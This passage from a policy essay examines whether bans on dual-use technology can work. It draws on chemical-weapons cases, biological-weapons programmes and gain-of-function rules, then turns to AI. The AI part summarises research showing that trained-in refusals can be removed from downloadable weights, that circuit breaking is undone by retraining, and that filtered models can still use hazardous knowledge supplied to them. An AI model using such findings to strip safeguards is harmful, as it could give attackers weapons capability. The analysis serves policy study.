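Eight states declared a combined 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons to the OPCW. They finished destroying them in July 2023, when the United States eliminated the last of its stockpile, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction. Fourteen states declared 97 plants that had produced chemical weapons. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful purposes. The conversions show that weapons and civilian products can be made with the same equipment, which is one reason the OPCW still inspects some of the converted plants.

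The ban on chemical weapons did not require governments to shut down the chemical industry. In 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared trade in about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals alone. Society has given up little because of the ban. Companies have to keep records and sometimes receive inspectors, but these burdens are small compared with losing a whole field of research or manufacturing.

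The states that destroyed their chemical weapons may not have wanted them very much. Soldiers can wear protective suits, the wind can carry a gas the wrong way, and the United States and Russia had nuclear weapons for deterrence. The success of the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a targeted ban can remove huge arsenals from a field entangled with civilian industry when their owners are willing to give them up. It is weaker evidence about bans on weapons that governments consider essential. Israel has signed the Convention without ratifying it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

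### Iraq's suppliers and the Australia Group

In 1984 United Nations experts confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian troops during the Iran–Iraq War. Iraq had built its chemical weapons programme largely with chemicals and equipment from ordinary companies, many of them in Western Europe. The programme operated under the name State Establishment for Pesticide Production, which was a good cover because a real pesticide manufacturer would have bought many of the same things.

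Iraq's orders looked innocent because the goods also had civilian uses. Few governments checked them, partly because most of the goods needed no export licence at the time, and partly because several Western governments preferred Iraq to Iran and had little wish to confront it.

In 1985 Australia brought together a group of supplier countries to coordinate their export controls. The Australia Group, which now has more than forty members, is an informal arrangement without a treaty. Its members keep common lists of chemicals and equipment that exporters need a licence to sell abroad. They also tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that a buyer turned away in one country cannot easily place the same order in another. Exporters can still sell to a pesticide company once officials are satisfied about who the buyer is and what the goods are for.

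Licensing made procurement slower and harder, but did not stop Iraq. Iraq looked for other suppliers, tried to make more ingredients at home, and kept using chemical weapons until the war ended in 1988. The United Nations did not place far broader controls on its imports until well after that. Export controls work best while the necessary goods come from a few cooperating countries, and become less effective as chemical manufacturing spreads. Some developing countries also resent the Group as a club of rich suppliers that restricts trade in technology the Convention allows them to have.

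### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed about twenty people and injured thousands. Aum was the kind of group Bostrom means when he writes of people whom threats of punishment do not deter.

The Convention was not yet in force at the time, and Japan had no law against making sarin. Export controls could not have caught most of Aum's purchases, because it bought supplies inside Japan through companies it controlled. These companies could pass as ordinary customers because the supplies had legitimate uses. But the attack also depended on concealment, and on official hesitation once that concealment began to fail. Police had evidence linking Aum to sarin before the Tokyo attack but moved slowly, partly because they were wary of investigating a religious organisation.

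Aum had money, trained chemists and its own production building, but the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure and its method of release was crude. Published chemistry and commercial supplies did not give the group everything it needed. It probably lacked some tacit knowledge, though haste also contributed to these problems, because the leaders expected a police raid. A chemical attack is therefore much harder than the attack in the easy nukes scenario.

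The Convention now requires every member to make these activities a crime under its own law, but not all members have done so. Among the 24 states in a United Nations conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, the OPCW counts 14 with comprehensive legislation, five with partial legislation and five with none, two of which are not members of the Convention. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* also describes work on guidelines to keep sellers from supplying toxic chemicals to terrorists. The laws and the guidelines are both aimed at domestic sales, through which Aum obtained its materials.

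### Chlorine and hidden stocks in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. More than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals were removed from the country or destroyed. OPCW inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that none of the declared chemicals remained, but they were never able to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete.

Syria's government under Bashar al-Assad amended its declaration to the OPCW 20 times, adding a production plant, four research facilities and activities with six further chemical agents. OPCW staff have raised 26 issues about the declaration since 2014 and resolved only seven. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors search more freely. More than 100 locations may have been connected with the programme, and by March 2026 the OPCW had visited 20. The programme stayed partly hidden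 mainly because inspectors did not know where to look and Assad's government kept misleading them. Nerve agents and the munitions to deliver them have almost no civilian use, so Syria's civilian chemical industry did not prevent inspectors from recognising them.

Water companies disinfect with chlorine and manufacturers use it to make plastics, and it is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. During the civil war, Syrian government forces dropped cylinders of it from helicopters, and OPCW investigators have attributed several such attacks to them. A January 2026 report covered an attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, in which a helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder that hit a system of caves and injured 35 people.

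Chlorine is both a weapon and a civilian product, and no inspector could have removed Syria's supply without harming its water system. Entanglement therefore explains why the means were available, but not why the attacks continued. The general-purpose criterion already made the attacks illegal, and the world knew about them while they were happening. In 2017, Russia protected Syria, its ally, by vetoing the renewal of the joint UN-OPCW investigation. The Convention's members responded in 2018 by giving the OPCW its own authority to identify the attackers in Syria. That authority does not automatically extend to other countries, and the OPCW still cannot attribute chemical attacks in Ukraine without a new decision by its members.

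A wider ban would not have solved the chlorine problem either. The Syrian government controlled the country's industry and was willing to break the law, so a domestic ban on chlorine would have relied on the attackers to enforce it.

### Novichok agents

Soviet chemists secretly developed the Novichok family of nerve agents during the last decades of the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in the early 1990s, but the agents were not on the Convention's schedules when it took effect. In 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter were both poisoned but survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility.

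Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first expansion of the schedules since the Convention began. When Navalny fell ill in August 2020, OPCW laboratories identified a nerve agent with a similar structure that was still not listed. Narrow bans are generally weak when their lists lag behind weapons development, but the lag mattered less here because Article II already made it illegal to hold these agents as weapons. Earlier listing would have required governments to declare them, but a government that wanted an assassination weapon would have kept it secret anyway.

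Concealment therefore explains this leak better than entanglement does. An assassination needs only a tiny amount compared with an army's arsenal, and observers are much less likely to notice it. Politics also made concealment safer, because no government had requested a challenge inspection in Russia despite decades of rumours about the agents.

### A drug-discovery model run in reverse

Pharmaceutical chemists use software to propose molecules and predict which ones might make good medicines, and they normally instruct it to avoid toxicity. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022) described changing their model to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. They worked with an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and were preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and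 biological weapons. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the score they had set. These included VX and other known agents that had not been in the training data, as well as unfamiliar molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic.

The experiment is striking evidence for premise 1, because the researchers had to change very little to make the same program serve both purposes. A ban on the dangerous software would have been hard to write without also banning the useful software. Chemists also need to predict toxicity to avoid it, so removing that ability would make drug discovery less safe.

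The experiment did not produce a chemical weapon. The researchers synthesised none of the molecules, so the toxicities are predictions, and such models make mistakes. They also did not show that anyone could manufacture the molecules, keep them stable or release them effectively. An attacker would still have to do all of that, and Aum struggled even though it already had a suitably toxic molecule, an agent that chemists had known for more than fifty years.

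New molecules threaten the schedules more than the ban itself. A state or group could choose a compound that appears on no list, and companies that screen orders against lists might not recognise its ingredients. But the general-purpose criterion would already prohibit making that compound as a weapon.

Since then, the OPCW has mostly responded with research and discussion, and none of its steps so far restricts what companies may do with a drug-discovery model. In 2024 it launched an AI research competition and held a conference on the subject with Morocco, and its Executive Council made emerging technologies a regular item on its agenda. A working group that began in December 2024 has written a report on topics including automated laboratories and software that predicts the properties of molecules. As of March 2026, the OPCW's scientific advisers had not yet formally adopted the report.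 In *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons*, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) called on the Convention's members to act on AI-driven threats before they develop further.

### Whether a ban on purposes can work

Most of the chemical industry is only partly entangled with chemical weapons. Civilian and weapons chemistry overlap heavily in research and basic ingredients, but finished nerve agents have so few peaceful uses that the world has only 28 declarable Schedule 1 facilities. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on a small part of the industry and treat the rest lightly. Large arsenals are also hard to explain as peaceful activity, because an army has to fill munitions, store them and train people to use them. Against programmes of that size, a ban based on purpose has worked well without much harm to industry.

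Chlorine comes much closer to full entanglement, and the ban does much less to prevent its use as a weapon. The ban lets investigators call a chlorine attack a crime, but it gives them no way to identify in advance the cylinder that a soldier will drop from a helicopter. The same is true of a small quantity of nerve agent held by a secret service. In both cases, a purpose-based ban depends on intelligence before an attack and punishment afterwards, and punishment depends on other governments' willingness to act.

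Premise 2 is therefore correct that the ban sometimes fails, but entanglement only partly explains why. Entanglement helped Iraq and Aum buy supplies and gave Syria's air force access to chlorine. Concealment matters more in the Novichok case and in the case of Syria's hidden stocks, and political reluctance made nearly all of the failures worse. Governments have been able to tolerate these failures because even the worst chemical attacks have killed thousands of people, not millions. They have had no reason to close the chemical industry to prevent the failures that remain.

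## Biological weapons, medicine and agriculture

An infectious disease, unlike a chemical weapon, can multiply and keep spreading long after an attack. A single evasion of a ban on biological weapons might therefore kill far more people than any chemical attack has, so biological weapons fit premise 3 better than any other existing weapons. Biological weapons also overlap more with civilian work than chemical weapons do.

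Harris's *Dual-Use Threats* gives several reasons why governments find biology hard to control. Microbes reproduce, so an inspector who counts the vials in a freezer learns little about how much someone could grow from them. Most dangerous organisms also occur in nature, so locking up laboratory samples doesn't remove the source, although collecting organisms from the wild takes skill. The relevant equipment once existed in relatively few countries, but much of it is now common in universities and companies.

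The vessels in which a weapons programme grows bacteria can also produce vaccines, antibiotics or animal feed. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), American and Russian weapons researchers once investigated crop diseases as a way to destroy harvests. Plant scientists study the same diseases. Biology has few obvious chokepoints, though the remaining stocks of smallpox virus and the companies that make DNA to order may be exceptions.

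### The purpose test in Article I

The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, and 189 states now belong to it. Like the later Chemical Weapons Convention, it relies on a general-purpose criterion. Article I forbids members to make, keep or acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The article names no organisms, so it also covers those made since 1972.

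Purpose is harder to judge in biology than in chemistry because quantity is a poorer guide to it. A single vial of bacteria could serve a research project or start a production run. The word "protective" creates a further difficulty, because a government that wants to vaccinate its soldiers against a disease has good reason to keep the organism and study how an enemy might spread it. Two laboratories could do nearly the same experiments, one for defence and one for attack, and an inspector might find no difference between them except their superiors' intentions.

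Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges members to share biological knowledge and materials for peaceful purposes, though according to *BWC Article X* (2025), each state decides for itself what that requires. A government that shut down biology to prevent weapons would be working against this part of the treaty.

The convention has no inspectorate, partly because its negotiators wanted an agreement quickly. In the late 1960s Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, considered them of little military use, and did not insist on verification, which it thought impractical. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the Council's five permanent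 members can veto an investigation. Members also exchange annual declarations about their biological work, but nobody checks the declarations.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme into the largest in the world. Harris puts the workforce at about 65,000 at its peak, spread over dozens of sites belonging to the KGB, two academies of science, and the ministries of defence, agriculture, health and the chemical industry. The institutes of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian side, had real pharmaceutical and industrial projects, but their main task was research on human pathogens, particularly making bacteria resistant to antibiotics and vaccines.

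Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But it took insiders to expose Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

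British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They knew from Pasechnik what to look for. They saw equipment and buildings that made little sense for vaccine work, but their hosts had a peaceful explanation for everything. The visits strengthened the experts' suspicions without producing proof that the Soviet government had to accept.

Biopreparat is strong evidence for premise 2, because its civilian cover worked for about 15 years. A real vaccine institute also needs microbiologists, high-containment laboratories and large growth vessels, so satellite photographs could not establish whether a site was making vaccines or weapons. But the programme faced no inspectors until 1991, so its long survival shows that a ban on entangled work can fail when nobody enforces it, but not that enforcement cannot work.

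### Al Hakam

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy the country's unconventional weapons. Iraqi officials told its inspectors that Al Hakam, a plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad, made protein for animal feed and a bacterial pesticide for farmers. The explanation was plausible because factories make such products in the same kind of vessel that Iraq had used to grow agents for weapons. After the war, staff at the plant did make some pesticide.

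The inspectors were bothered that the site's buildings stood unusually far apart and that it had more security than a feed factory seemed to need, but neither was conclusive. They made better progress when they stopped asking what the equipment could do and began tracing what Iraq had bought. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported far more nutrient medium for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used for diagnosis, the purpose Iraq had given. Iraqi officials could not convincingly explain where the rest had gone.

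In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents at the Al Hakam plant. It admitted putting them into weapons only in August, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The first admission came before he defected, though many accounts attribute both admissions to the defection. UNSCOM supervised the plant's demolition in 1996.

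Civilian cover therefore delayed the inspectors by four years but did not stop them. The quantities Iraq bought were too large for its civilian explanation, and Article I likewise uses "quantities" as a test of peaceful purpose. A smaller programme might have bought its supplies without arousing suspicion. UNSCOM also had powers that no ordinary treaty gives, because Iraq had lost a war and could not sell its oil freely until it cooperated. The case shows that inspectors can tell a disguised weapons plant from a feed factory if they can demand records from both buyer and seller and keep returning for years.

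### The draft protocol of 2001

Evidence from Iraq and the Soviet defectors led the convention's members to reconsider verification. In 1991 they set up a group of experts to examine possible measures, and in 1994 they began negotiating a legally binding protocol. The 2001 draft would have created an international organisation, required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and allowed visits to those sites and investigations of suspected violations.

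According to Harris, European governments and moderate non-aligned countries supported declarations and inspections in the negotiations, while China and more radical non-aligned countries wanted technical assistance and an end to export controls. Russia tried to narrow the convention's prohibitions. The Clinton White House favoured measures that would make cheating riskier and more expensive, but US government departments wanted to protect secret biodefence work and the American drug industry.

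In July 2001 the new administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft protocol. American officials argued it would not catch cheats, since a government could hide its weapons work at an undeclared site or explain it away at a declared one. They also said visits would expose biodefence secrets and commercial information, and that the protocol might weaken export controls. The objections about cheating and secrets closely match the detection and disclosure problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

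Supporters of the protocol replied that nobody had promised certain detection. They argued that having to file declarations and prepare for visits would make cheating riskier. They also said that the draft let hosts shield sensitive equipment from view, and that chemical companies already operated under inspections required by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some added that American negotiators, who now dismissed the visits as too weak, had themselves insisted on weakening them.

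The strongest American argument was that the draft's visits would not reliably detect violations. They would have resembled the 1991 tour of Biopreparat more than UNSCOM's years in Iraq, and a prepared host could probably have hidden a weapons program from them. This was a weaker reason for having no visits at all, because even the inconclusive Biopreparat tour gave Western governments information they had lacked. Harris also reports that the new administration's officials disliked arms control in general, and verification of this treaty in particular, so the technical objections may not have decided the matter.

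### Where the talks stand

For the next two decades, members mostly held annual meetings on subjects such as laboratory safety. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention. *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) lists the group's seven topics, which include compliance and verification. The group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025 and has kept meeting since.

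Richard Guthrie, who writes a daily record of the negotiations, reported in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) that delegates at the August 2026 session had agreed the vast majority of the text, including nearly all of the part on verification. But that part mainly sets out what future discussions of verification might cover. If the negotiations succeed, the convention will gain new bodies for scientific advice and for cooperation, but members will still have to negotiate any inspections.

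The group's mandate ends this December, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". President Trump proposed another route in September 2025, telling the United Nations that his administration would develop an AI-based verification system. *The Invisible Inspectors*, an article in the personal newsletter Malone News, describes ideas such as monitoring DNA orders and equipment purchases, but no such system is operating.

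The lack of inspectors also hurts governments that may have done nothing wrong. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of running more than 300 laboratories abroad in breach of the convention. As La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes, he offered no documented evidence, but the convention has no body that could examine the sites and clear the accused. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but the rules for doing so are in dispute. Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked for a review of them in October 2026, according to Russian state news agency Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

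Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. Part of the reason must also be that the weapons act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. Almost nobody can verify the ban, yet there has been very little known use, so poor enforcement doesn't automatically lead to widespread violation.

### Research that is both protective and dangerous

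Biopreparat and Al Hakam had hostile purposes that somebody could in principle discover, but some dangerous research has no hostile purpose. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to control mice with a contraceptive instead of pesticides unexpectedly produced a lethal form of mousepox. Article I did not apply to them because their aim was peaceful, but their published results suggested how someone else might make a more dangerous pathogen.

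Ten years later two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. H5N1 had killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily, because knowing this would help public health agencies recognise a threatening strain and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape from a laboratory or that somebody would copy the work. Experiments like these, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties, are called gain-of-function research.

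Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* recounts that H5N1 researchers first stopped work voluntarily, until January 2013, and that the American government published new rules the next month. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and the coronaviruses SARS and MERS. The pause was narrow. It affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

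The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case reviews, in which applicants had to show that no safer method would answer their question. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* (2017) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who objected that some questions can only be answered by dangerous experiments, so the test would approve the work that worried him. He thought much better of a more detailed policy that the Biden administration issued in 2024, and gave it an A minus.

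### American policy since May 2025

That policy barely had a chance to operate. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" while officials wrote a stricter policy. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, staff in the infectious disease institute listed projects that might fit the description, then removed those they judged not dangerous. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to an agency statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

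The suspensions affected much more than research on viruses that might start a pandemic. Treatment Action Group, an American organisation that campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so scientists do not normally consider it a likely source of a sudden outbreak. Other suspended projects studied human antibodies to pathogens without using the pathogens themselves.

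The replacement policy (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July and published on 28 July, no longer relies on lists of pathogens. It bars federal funding for research on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to useful treatments, and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. If research only might produce such an outcome, an independent board must review it first. Purely computational work is generally exempt. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

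Under Article I, whether an experiment is allowed depends on its purpose, while under the new policy it depends on what the experiment might produce. The new test suits research like the H5N1 studies, where everyone means well. But it requires scientists to predict their results, which the Australian mousepox team could not have done. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, makes a similar objection in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. She says researchers run experiments because they don't know what will happen.

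Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks agencies could apply the new U.S. policy on dangerous gain-of-function research in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology fears the policy will hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Others welcome it. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, approves of sending unclear cases to reviewers, because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. CIDRAP expects the policy to take effect in mid-November, and the NIH has said 40 projects will stay suspended until then.

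Memoli's decision is an example of an enforcer choosing a wide ban over a narrow one. If his staff had wrongly removed a project from the list, the agency would have been responsible, whereas pausing harmless research mostly hurt scientists and patients. Still, the suspensions affected a few dozen of the tens of thousands of projects that the NIH supports, far short of a shutdown of microbiology. The wider ban also has gaps. Universities that take federal money must report relevant work funded by others, but the policy does not outlaw privately funded experiments, and scientists in other countries can continue without American grants.

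### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed or right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set of forms. For example, its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 specialists thought it would take at least a decade.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and have few natural enemies. They proposed that nobody should create such bacteria, and that funders should not support attempts to create them, without strong new evidence that they would be safe. One of the scientists, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell.

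The proposal came early enough to cause little disruption, since no medicine in use requires mirror bacteria and no company sells them. The scientists could therefore limit their proposal to the whole organism and leave alone research on individual mirror molecules, some of which may become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. By contrast, the H5N1 debate began after the experiments were finished, when researchers had already built careers and surveillance plans around them.

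The most concrete step since then is a footnote in the American policy of July 2026, which includes the creation of mirror organisms among the research that federal agencies may not fund. According to Huxiu's translation, no government has yet passed a law against creating them, and some scientists consider a ban premature. Scientists' agreement not to make mirror organisms may also become harder to keep as the science advances, because work on mirror molecules could produce many of the parts that a mirror cell needs. The case shows that scientists can agree to give up a dangerous project before anyone depends on it, but so far almost nobody has had a reason to break the agreement.

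### Shared knowledge and unshared skill

A biology textbook and a weapons manual may share much of their content, but someone who has read both may still be unable to grow a culture without contaminating it. Two scholars base the strongest objection to premise 1 on this point, arguing that people who fear biological weapons pay too much attention to published information and too little to tacit knowledge.

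In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared state weapons programmes with Aum Shinrikyo's, drawing partly on interviews with former weapons scientists. She found that stable teams whose members could learn from one another predicted success far better than money, equipment or documents did. When Soviet managers moved production of an anthrax weapon from Sverdlovsk to a new plant in Kazakhstan, they sent experienced staff as well as instructions, but production there still took years to get working. In Iraq, secrecy and fear of the regime discouraged scientists from sharing what they knew. Aum tried biological weapons before it turned to sarin, but is not known to have made anybody ill with them.

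Her findings give a reason to value even a ban that some programmes evade. A programme that must stay secret has to split its staff into small groups, limit whom they talk to and avoid outside experts, all of which makes it harder to pass on skills. The ban can therefore slow the work even if nobody discovers the programme.

Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), studied experiments that had alarmed the public. In 2002 a team in New York State announced that it had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many commentators concluded that terrorists could soon do the same. Vogel talked to the scientists and learned that one essential preparation worked for some people in the laboratory and failed for others who followed the same protocol. Although the published method was accurate, a reader could not easily have repeated the experiment from it.

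Both scholars make a good case that dangerous information is not the same as a dangerous capability. But their evidence separates experts from beginners more clearly than it separates weapons work from civilian work. The skills that Aum lacked are common among people who make vaccines or study infections, and Biopreparat recruited ordinary microbiologists. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before a trial, and a later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had acquired his skill by developing vaccines.

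Premise 1 is therefore largely true of the skills of trained biologists, but it matters less for would-be attackers without that training. That could change if new tools let beginners do what once took years of practice.

### Testing whether AI replaces experience

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might be such a tool. They can answer questions at any hour and help diagnose failed experiments, as a supervisor would. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence,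 using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructor, and the models ran without the safety filters that normally block some answers.

Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the group without them. With so few successes, the result is very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected 19 per cent to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Given how hard the tasks turned out to be, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

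Other results suggest AI may have a modest benefit. The group with AI did better at growing human cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also made more progress at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they devised after seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

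Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. That fits Vogel's and Ouagrham-Gormley's view, since a video can show techniques, such as handling a dish of cells, that a written answer can only describe. Another result fits their view less well. Specialists had thought that people learn cell culture from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners without AI managed it on their own. Some tacit knowledge may be easier to pick up than people assume, at least for someone with good equipment and eight weeks for trial and error.

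The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But the models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that current AI could do.

Tests on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered biology questions and wrote code for biological problems, with or without language models. They did not have to handle living cultures. AI raised their average accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. Assisted beginners often matched or beat experts, although AI made no clear difference on one set of long virology questions.

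The two experiments used different people and tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. They suggest that AI has so far given beginners more of the knowledge than the skill that biology shares with weapons work. Better models could narrow that gap by interpreting photographs and video of an experiment, and automated laboratories could reduce manual work. In July 2026 Matt Field of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported that would-be attackers still face many obstacles. An expert in his article, quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*, expected the situation to be "much more risky" within a year unless somebody intervened.

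## Dangerous AI and ordinary computing

A government can close a weapons plant and leave a vaccine plant open, even if both use the same equipment. A large language model is harder to divide because all its abilities come from the same billions of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. Nobody can reliably find the weights behind a dangerous ability and delete them. A targeted ban on dangerous AI therefore depends on whether developers can keep such an ability out of a general model, or at least away from people who would misuse it.

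Developers have a better chance of keeping specialised facts out of a model than of keeping out general skills. The result of one experiment on bird flu, for example, may appear in only a few training documents, which developers can try to exclude. Models learn general skills such as programming, planning and research from an enormous range of text and practice, and much of the work people want models to do requires these skills.

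### Leaving facts out of the training data

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions. The information stays inside the model, and anyone who can download the weights can train the refusals away, often in a few hundred steps. Filtering happens earlier, when developers remove documents on the dangerous subject from the training text so that the model never learns what they contain.

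*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Training sets run to hundreds of millions of documents, too many to examine closely, so the filter has two stages. First, a simple program looks for words that are common in papers on dangerous biology. More than 90 per cent of documents contain too few of these words to be flagged and are kept. A small language model then scores the rest, and the filter drops those that score above a threshold. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training did. A stricter version skips the second stage and drops every document the word list catches, about one in 12.

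O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, then gave the models a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Someone could score 46 per cent on this test just by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no loss of ability on general tests, which covered 53 subjects outside biology as well as common sense and reading.

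Those tests are less informative about what biologists would lose. O'Brien and colleagues checked school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the dangerous material, which is what a virologist would miss. Filtering can separate dangerous biology from law or history quite cleanly, but separating it from research that protects people against disease is much harder.

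When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That was more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training could resist. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

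The retraining took only about 17 hours on two powerful chips, so a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting suitable text would be harder, since the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. The protection from leaving data out seems less durable in models trained on genomes, where researchers have restored some of the missing ability through further training.

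Filtering also fails when someone supplies the information at the time of use. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues asked models 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts. Filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because filtering had not affected their ability to understand a text. Circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

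This gap matters because many AI systems can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with the same search tool could find the information without the model, so the model may add little. That is true of an expert, but a beginner might find the right paper and still need it explained.

Other researchers have found that filtering toxic text does not reliably make models less toxic or less willing to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise scientific facts because these come from a small share of the training documents, while a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering is unlikely to remove programming skill either, because a model can learn it from millions of harmless documents.

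### Hacking as a by-product of programming

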